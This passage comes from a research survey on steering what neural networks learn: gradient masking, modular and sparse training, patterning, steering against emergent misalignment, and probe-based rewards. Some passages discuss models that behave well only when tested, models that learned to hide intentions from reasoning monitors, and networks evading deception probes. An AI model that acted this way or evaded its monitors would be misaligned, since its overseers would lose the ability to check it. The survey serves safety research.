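
leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved part was removed, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, since an ordinary model learns fully from every text the filter misses. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, even though the reserved part stayed the same size. All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones.

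### Why unlabelled text drifts to the reserved part

Nothing in the procedure directs an unlabelled Spanish story to the reserved weights. It mostly ends up there because of how gradients work. For a weight that connects two neurons,

slope of the loss = activity of the sending neuron × effect of the receiving neuron's input on the loss

Once labelled Spanish stories have trained the reserved neurons to respond to Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories activate them too. Because the neurons are active, training on these stories changes their weights more, which prepares them to respond to the next Spanish story. Researchers call this absorption.

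To check this, Shilov and colleagues took a trained model, turned off all masking and measured the gradients from new stories, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved weights, and English stories mainly affected the others. But the unreserved weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. So the size of the gradients alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the researchers suspect that their direction matters too.

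Absorption presumably works only if the unlabelled texts resemble the labelled ones. In this experiment, stories lost their labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, which may also be the least likely to activate the reserved neurons.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The second test used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. These labels apply to whole articles, so an article labelled "medicine" may contain a lot of biology. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

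The table compares each model with an ordinary model that reaches the same final loss. A figure of 38% means that the ordinary model could reach that loss with 38% less computing. A high figure is therefore desirable for biology but undesirable for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
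| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | about 6% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it slowed learning on general topics by about 6%. The filters have negative figures for this slowdown because all the models trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered models spent more of those steps on general topics.

A high loss doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, because a little fine-tuning may bring it back. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for making a trained model "unlearn" something, needed only 13 million biology tokens. The masked model needed 92 million, as many as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The masked model's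 slightly weaker general knowledge may explain part of its resistance to relearning. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that its general knowledge was equally weak, it relearned biology at about the same rate as the masked model in the later stages of fine-tuning.

Even before the reserved weights were removed, the network was also only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. This matters if developers want to keep a complete version for trusted biologists. Looser masking improved the complete version considerably, and removal still worked well.

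### Several modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to produce many versions of a model from one training run. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. Texts on that subject always train its module, but train the rest of the network only part of the time. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Developers can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Producing them by filtering would take 16 training runs.

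The researchers scored each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means no difference from the fully trained ordinary model, and a low score means successful removal. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering did about equally well at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. A simpler approach, which trained a model on filtered data and then added a separate LoRA correction for each subject, also did about as well. But these corrections interfered with one another when several were active, unlike GRAM's modules.

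Removal became more effective at larger sizes, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the method in its production models when the study appeared in July 2026. The researchers don't know how the later stages of training would affect the separation.

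### Memorisation sinks

Developers sometimes want to remove from a model the exact wording of particular texts, such as private or copyrighted material that appears many times in the training data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a strict division, in which repeated texts trained only reserved neurons and all other texts trained only the remaining neurons. The remaining neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated texts, which also contain ordinary grammar and facts. Removing the reserved neurons also made the model worse at predicting new text, because the other neurons had come to depend on them while both were active during training. Selective gradient masking guards against this dependence by switching off the reserved neurons during training on some of the general text.

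In the memorisation sinks method, every text trains a set of shared neurons, which made up 70% of each MLP layer in the main small-scale experiment. The other 30% were sinks, and each text had an ID number that switched on a fixed selection of them. Thousands of texts reinforce general patterns such as grammar, but the exact wording of one story rarely helps with another, so later training tends to erase it from the shared neurons. Most other texts leave many of that story's sinks switched off, so wording stored there lasts longer.

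Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. An ordinary model had a much lower loss on repeated stories than on new ones, which is a sign of memorisation. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and training on the repeated stories still helped the models predict new ones. But much of the memorisation may have remained, and the researchers did not test whether a determined attacker could extract the memorised text. The method also needs every copy of a text to have the same ID. In small-scale tests, it worked well when 10% of the IDs were wrong, but not when half were.

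*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives every source, such as an encyclopedia article, its own selection of sinks. Selections can overlap, so a small pool can serve many sources. For example, there are 38,760 ways to choose 6 neurons from 20. Turning off an article's sinks largely removed the facts that appeared only in that article. A fact repeated in many sources would presumably be stored in the shared neurons, as grammar is.

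### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods have to be in place when pretraining begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, developed a method called REX for models that have already learned the unwanted subject. It works on mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each layer chooses which of the small networks, or experts, process a token. REX proceeds as follows:

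1. It counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous texts and for general ones. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that hazardous texts favour most, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model further. Hazardous texts change only the new experts, and general texts change only the old ones. The routers learn to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens elsewhere.
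3. It removes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to disrupt the hazardous knowledge that remains.

Developers can later put the new experts back to recover a complete model. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The last two columns give the scores after further fine-tuning on general instructions.

| Model | Original | New experts in place | New experts removed | REX after fine-tuning | RMU alone after fine-tuning |
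|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 60.8% |

REX clearly beat RMU after fine-tuning, but the test favoured REX. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back during fine-tuning, when the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned about hazardous biology, and then removed them. Someone fine-tuning the public version would not have those experts, and this comparison doesn't show how quickly the knowledge would return in that case.

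The new experts also held only part of the knowledge. On Intern-S2, removing them before the RMU step lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of old experts at random lowered it to 78.9%. The RMU step accounted for more of the drop than the removal did, since the score fell to 29.6% only after that step.

### Contents that depend on one another

Stories in English and Spanish share few words, so they are fairly easy to separate. Biology and medicine overlap much more. In the Wikipedia test, even the weak filter made the model worse at neighbouring subjects, although it removed no articles about them. Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed hazardous biology. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions in a test of general knowledge but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the score.

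One cause of such damage is that networks store different contents in the same weights even when they don't have to. Ghosal and colleagues made networks memorise ordinary stories or random strings of tokens, then looked for the neurons responsible and removed them. They could remove the random strings with little harm to the model, but not the stories. They also proved that, in a simplified network and under certain assumptions, gradient descent memorises a natural text by reusing the features that support general prediction, even though separate ones are available. Reserved components can help because they change where training stores content.

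These designs can't separate two abilities if one requires the other. Making vaccines takes some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons, so a model without that knowledge would be worse at both. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could also restore removed knowledge by putting it in the prompt. When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM online, the discussion turned to whether it would remain useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves.

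Values may be harder to place than any subject. Someone can label a text as virology, but honesty affects how a model should answer questions on every subject, so there is no obvious set of texts for training a separate honesty module. A developer would also hardly want a model that works equally well without honesty.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A developer who knows which weights hold a network's knowledge of biology still doesn't know how the network uses them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage superposition by leaving each neuron very few connections.

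The OpenAI researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. It kept all of them at first and then gradually fewer, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. In those models, a neuron that reads a residual stream 2,000 numbers wide has about two incoming weights instead of the usual 2,000. The program also kept only about a quarter of the network's internal activity.

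Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the network stayed fixed at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Fixing only the parts in the circuit at their average activity badly damaged performance on the task.

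### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One detects that there is a mark, and the other distinguishes the two types.

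| Token | Detector | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | positive | positive |
| Opening single mark | positive | negative |
| Anything else | about zero | about zero |

An attention head in a later layer then uses the detector to decide where to look and the type to decide what to copy. At the position where the text should close, the head gives each earlier position a share of its attention proportional to e^(match), where the match depends on the detector. Suppose the match is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The opening mark then gets

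e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + 20) ≈ 0.99

of the attention. The head copies a value close to that mark's type, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and this makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The components therefore do little else, although some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues worked out two more circuits by hand, and each of the three took a researcher about a day.

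### Predicting a failure

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one square bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The network detects every opening bracket, and an attention head that attends equally to all earlier tokens averages the results:

estimated depth = opening brackets ÷ tokens so far

A second attention head then checks whether this average is high enough for a nested list.

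Anyone who understands this method can predict its mistakes. In a simplified case, a nested list has two opening brackets and a flat list has one. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 for the nested list and 0.1 for the flat one, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, and the circuit will treat it as flat. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list should make the circuit treat a flat list as nested.

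Both failures occurred in the complete sparse network. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so reading the sparse network exposed a weakness in models that nobody had read. This suggests that sparse and dense networks can have something in common, but it doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since a different method of counting could also fail on long lists.

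### Can small circuits mislead?

A small, sensible-looking circuit may still be a poor account of what the network does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the word after a phrase should be "is" if the phrase mentions a man and "when" if it mentions a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

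Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. In these, a circuit can get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time. But many of the circuits were nearly always wrong, so they had been solving the task differently from the model.

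Drori removed parts of the network by setting their activity to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set it to its average, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. The bracket experiment is stronger evidence than a circuit's size because the predicted failures occurred in the whole network, so they don't depend on what the search removed.

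Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits altogether and examined single weights. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

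recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.00004 above normal, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A good rule had to recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

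| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly made single weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still had no rule that reliably predicted when they mattered. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules can't express, since the rules rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Even a good rule doesn't explain what a weight computes.

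### The price of readability

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never be as efficient, because modern hardware processes full tables of weights much faster than scattered weights. They improved both ability and readability by making a network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they have not been able to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

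Using a sparse network as a guide to a dense one can reduce the resources needed. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. Gao and colleagues suggest training such sparse models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, when fully explaining the dense model would take too many resources.

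It is far from clear that such behaviour has a circuit small enough to read. Commenting on Gao's online summary (posted as leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

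### Control without understanding, and the reverse

Reserved components let designers choose where a network stores particular content without explaining how it works. A masked model's knowledge of biology is as opaque as any other network's, but developers can remove it and compare the result with a filtered model. This is another counterexample to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, because the developers shaped the learned structure for a purpose without reading it. The method works only for content that people can label before training.

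Sparse training bears on premise 3 instead. It makes some of the learned structure readable, but training still determines that structure. Nobody at OpenAI decided that the network should count brackets by averaging, and a programmer would have chosen a method that also works on long lists. The researchers found the flaw by reading the circuit, but sparse training gave them no way to specify a better algorithm.

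A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is difficult for both approaches. Developers have no labelled texts that would direct this behaviour into a removable module. They might recognise it in a network they could read, but the networks sparse enough to read are still too limited to behave this way.

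## Steering internal structure during training

Engineers who reserve modules or force weights to zero decide how to do so before training starts. Engineers can also measure which structures are forming inside an ordinary network, then change the training to encourage or prevent them. They can do this by changing how much each piece of training text counts, or by changing the network's internal activity or rewards as it learns.

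### Patterning

Interpretability researchers usually start with a trained network and try to work out what internal structure its training produced. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) take up the reverse problem of finding the training data that would produce a chosen structure.

Designers first need numbers that describe internal structure, called structural coordinates. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of its weights a probability that depends on how well that setting predicts the data. A structural coordinate is the average of some chosen quantity over all these settings, using those probabilities. For an attention head, the quantity might be how much the loss rises when that head's weights vary and all the others stay at their trained values. A program estimates the average by adding random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights vary around the trained solution.

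A small change in the training data changes these coordinates:

d*μ* = *χ* d*h*

Here d*h* lists the changes in how much each kind of text counts, and d*μ* lists the resulting changes in the coordinates. The numbers in the table *χ* are susceptibilities. Physicists use the same word for how strongly a material responds to, for example, a magnetic field. To find the data that would produce a desired change, Wang and Murfet reverse the equation:

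d*h* = *χ*† d*μ*

*χ*† is the pseudoinverse of *χ*. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect, or comes as close as possible.

Suppose there are two kinds of text and two coordinates, and *χ* = diag(2, 0.1):

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on coordinate 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on coordinate 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Raising the first coordinate by one unit takes a shift of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 towards text A, and raising the second by one unit takes a shift of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 towards text B. The equation holds only for small shifts, so the second prediction is much less reliable. If the 0.1 were zero, reweighting these texts would not move the second coordinate, and designers would have to find other data or change the architecture.

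In a real network, each kind of text affects many coordinates at once. But singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can rewrite any such table as a list of pairs. Each pair links one pattern in the data to one combination of coordinates, and has a strength that plays the same role as the 2 or the 0.1.

Researchers can measure susceptibilities without retraining the network on altered data. They vary the weights of one attention head slightly and check whether the loss on a particular token rises and falls with the loss on text in general. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one suggests that it makes the token less likely.

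### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. They used a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, 16 attention heads and no MLP layers. In this network, the second strongest pair in the susceptibility table roughly links repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit.

They scored training tokens by how strongly they showed this data pattern. Then they trained new networks, four per setting, in which the highest-scoring tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads hardly formed when these tokens had zero weight, but formed earlier and responded more strongly to repetition when the tokens had double or quadruple weight. Normally trained networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weighting often had three.

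Removing the repeated sequences had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. In the runs Wang and Murfet compared, the normally trained network predicted ordinary text best.

Anyone who knows what the induction circuit does could have guessed that repeated text encourages it, so the experiment mainly checks that the measurements point in the right direction.

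### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment is a harder test, because the useful data were not obvious in advance. Small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking that the two counts matched. Earlier researchers had found that some networks learn the first rule and some the second.

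A Bayesian learner chooses between rules that fit equally well by comparing their local learning coefficients. This coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. Consider all the settings near a solution whose loss is within some small margin of the solution's own loss. Then halve the margin and see how much the region of acceptable settings shrinks:

*λ* = −log₂(volume within half the margin ÷ volume within the full margin)

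For example, if a network has one weight *w* and its loss is *w*², halving the margin shrinks the acceptable range by a factor of √2, so *λ* is ½. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the acceptable area halves and *λ* is 1. If the second weight has no effect, *λ* is ½ again. A low coefficient means much of the network can vary without much effect on the loss, and in this sense the solution is simple.

After *n* examples, the odds in favour of rule A over an equally accurate rule B are roughly

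*n* raised to the power (*λ* of B − *λ* of A)

With 200,000 examples, a rule whose coefficient is ½ lower than another's is favoured by odds of about 450 to 1. Designers can therefore favour one rule by adding data that raise the other's coefficient.

Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training sequences affected the coefficients for three networks that checked nesting and three that counted. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They raised the coefficient mainly for networks that checked nesting, so adding more of them should favour counting. "Almost equal" sequences, such as ")())()", have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets tend to come early. They had the opposite effect, so adding more of them should favour nesting.

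The researchers generated many new sequences of each type, used them to replace other incorrect sequences, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They then tested the networks on sequences like "))((", which a network rejects if it checks nesting but accepts if it counts.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
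| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. With more "almost equal" sequences, more networks learned to check nesting, but many still did not.

Both rules give the same answer for every added sequence, so no training example shows which rule is right. Developers face a similar problem when a model's good behaviour fits both a narrow rule and a broad one. If patterning worked for values, they could favour the broad rule without anticipating every situation where the two differ. But Wang and Murfet already had networks that followed each rule and a test that told them apart. To apply the method to honesty, developers would need something like a reliably honest model and a way to recognise it.

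### The assumptions behind patterning

The theory describes very small changes in the data, but the sequences added in the bracket experiment made up about 18% of one altered dataset and 36% of the other. This may explain why the second intervention worked for a reason nobody had predicted. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise the coefficient for counting, but Wang and Murfet found that the coefficients for both rules had fallen, and the one for nesting had fallen further.

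The theory also assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour. Some evidence supports this, including the success of these experiments, but no one has proved it for networks in general.

Another obstacle is the amount of computing required. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computing as training the network. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger networks, because the computing needed for training grows faster than the computing needed to measure one trained network. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. So far they have changed the data only once, before training, but they hope eventually to adjust it as structures form.

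### Intentional design

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a broader programme of this kind, which it set out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026, shortly after raising $150 million. The essay compares ordinary training to selective breeding, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust something and try again. Goodfire wants training to be more like genetic engineering, in which developers see what each example would teach a network and choose which parts it learns. The company has a commercial interest in this vision, but it describes its techniques as early. Its founders said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, that the techniques probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

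The first step is to divide a gradient update into parts with labels. Goodfire does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream and a label, which a language model can write automatically. For each feature, the program calculates

average over positions of (activity of the feature × overlap between its direction and the gradient)

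A large result suggests that training on this text would change the network's use of that feature.

Goodfire gives the example of simple mathematics written in the style of a pirate. A network trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and starts to talk like a pirate. The labelled parts of the update include the mathematics, the pirate talk, and accidental features of the text, such as an encouraging tone and sentences that begin with "So". If a user complains about the pirate talk, a program could find the matching parts and leave them out of the update. Goodfire imagines a language model eventually doing this for every example, guided by a written constitution.

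The company admits that this problem has easier solutions, such as rewriting the texts in normal English. Its method would be more useful for lessons that developers did not notice in the data. But the method can exclude only what the labels cover, and existing tools describe a network's activity incompletely.

### Why deleting a direction fails

An obvious way to leave out the pirate talk is to remove its direction from every gradient update. If *g* is the gradient and *v* is the pirate direction, with length one, the edited gradient is

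*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *v*)*v*

Goodfire reports that this eventually fails because the network finds another way to express the same thing. A little algebra shows why. The overlap between the original gradient and the edited one is

*g* · *g*′ = ‖*g*′‖²

This is positive unless the edit removes the entire gradient. A small enough step along the edited gradient therefore still improves the network's predictions of pirate texts, and one way to improve them is to predict pirate words in some other way. Training pushes the network to learn pirate talk as long as doing so improves its predictions of the training texts. Goodfire calls attempts to work against this pressure "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients.

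Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the pressure instead. During fine-tuning, developers add a fixed push towards the unwanted trait to the network's internal activity. They remove the push before anyone uses the model. In a simplified case, let *w* be how strongly the network's own weights produce pirate talk and *s* the strength of the push, and suppose the training texts call for a total of 1:

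loss = (*w* + *s* − 1)²

Without a push, training raises the weight *w* from 0 to 1. With a push of 1, the loss is already zero, so *w* stays at 0 and the pirate talk disappears when developers remove the push. With a push of 0.8, training raises *w* to 0.2, and it stays there after the push is removed.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in the same year, takes the opposite approach. It removes the unwanted concept's directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning, so the network has to learn the task without using them. Neel Nanda, a co-author, explains in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this can succeed because gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If the data allow a solution that the designers want, the intervention only has to make the unwanted one harder to reach. But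 if the network can only do the task by getting around the intervention, it probably will. Pirate texts are an example of this second case, because a network can't predict them well without predicting pirate words.

### Tests on emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested several of these methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In this case, a model can also fit the training data by learning to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious in general.

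Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on incorrect financial advice. It then gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test questions, compared with 0% before. To prevent this, they looked for internal features that changed during the harmful fine-tuning. They kept 20 that could both cause bad behaviour in the original model and reduce it in the harmful one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an extra penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction:

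total loss = ordinary loss + strength × (harmful change in the 20 features)²

The penalty applies only when training moves the features in the unwanted direction. It reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, and the models still learned most of the narrow task. Although the features came only from the financial experiment, penalizing them also worked for subjects such as health and law.

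However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model on the same data several more times, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. But when they replaced that layer's activity with the original model's activity as the model wrote its answers, the bad behaviour disappeared. The misalignment was therefore probably coming through other features in that layer, which were not being penalised. A new search found some of these features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

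*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more durable result. The experimenters removed a small set of directions from the network's activity during fine-tuning, as in concept ablation. None of 2,100 test answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after normal fine-tuning and 27.5% when they removed random directions instead. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.024%. Removing the directions from the weights instead of the activity made no difference to misalignment. Removing a set of directions may be harder to evade than penalising a list of features, or this set may have covered more of what the network could use.

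The choice of direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice reduced that model's misalignment, while removing a direction from a model trained on insecure code increased misalignment. Developers who act on an inaccurate reading of a network can therefore increase its misalignment.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared several methods on nine tasks in which every training example showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. On average, preventative steering balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than concept ablation did. Their own method did better still, though the differences were uncertain. It works like preventative steering but replaces the fixed push with a small add-on trained to produce the unwanted trait. Developers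 attach the add-on during fine-tuning, keep its weights fixed, and remove it afterwards.

One of these tasks resembles the pirate example. The researchers trained a model only on French text written in a cipher, which shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. With the add-on, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw a normally spelled French word during this training.

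### Rewarding a model for fewer false claims

Goodfire's main demonstration uses internal activity as a source of rewards. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as facts, in a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Gemma answers thousands of factual questions, and a stronger model with web search marks which claims are false. The researchers use these labels to train probes, small programs that estimate from Gemma's internal activity whether a claim is false.
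2. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Other probes judge whether the withdrawal or correction is a good one. They read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the responses that these probes rate highly.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from resolving claims that the probes had flagged. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

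The training itself therefore accounts for only part of the headline figure. When the researchers gave the original Gemma the same probes and inserted its corrections, it already made roughly 30% fewer false claims. The trained model without probes made 10% fewer. Its answers still contained about 63 checkable claims each, so it did not reduce false claims by saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

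Using probes for the rewards was about 90 times cheaper than using the stronger model with web search. But the stronger model had both labelled the training data and judged the results, so any systematic mistakes could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Can training spoil the signal?

Critics worry that training on an interpretability signal will teach networks to avoid detection. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of this objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called such training "the most forbidden technique". If developers penalise a network whenever a probe detects deception, the network may become less deceptive, or it may represent deception in a way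 the probe misses. Either change lowers the penalty, but in the second case the developers also lose a tool for checking the finished model.

Some of the evidence for this comes from models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning could learn to hide their intentions from it. The return of misalignment in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment is closer to the case critics have in mind, because the penalty applied to internal features. But it supports only part of the objection. Misalignment returned through features outside the fixed list, but the network was still readable, since the same search method could find the new features.

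Goodfire's first reply is that the probe in the hallucination experiment read a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never changed, rather than the model being trained. In ordinary training against a probe, gradients can pass through the probe into the network and show how to change its activity so that the probe detects less. In this experiment, the trained model could affect the reward only through the text it wrote. It could still have learned to write false claims that the probe would miss, but disguising its own internal activity would not have raised its reward.

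The results fit this explanation. After training, the reward probes worked about as well for choosing corrections on the trained model as on the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier than evading the probe, but they warn that this could change with more training. The result also covers only one behaviour, making false claims, which are fairly easy to check against outside sources. A frozen copy would help less with deception that shows only in the trained model's activity, because the copy might process the same text quite differently.

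Goodfire's second reply is to use some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final test can use slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a network for a long time. This would work only if the two sets of tools miss different things. Suppose there are 100 ways for a network to represent deception, and the training tool can detect 90 of them. Training may then leave only the other 10. An independent test that detects 90% would still find 9 of these, but a test that misses the same 10 would find none. Goodfire acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, and that its proposal is untested.

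Nanda considers some versions of such training much riskier than others. If developers train against a fixed probe, they can probably train a new one afterwards that still works. Retraining the probe every hundred steps may gradually make the network hard for any probe to read, though this is a guess that needs testing. Nanda also points out that researchers don't yet have reliable lie detectors, so the value of keeping interpretability for final tests is still uncertain. One critic replied that AI companies should have to show that a useful method doesn't hide bad behaviour before they adopt it, but they tend to adopt it unless someone has shown that it does.

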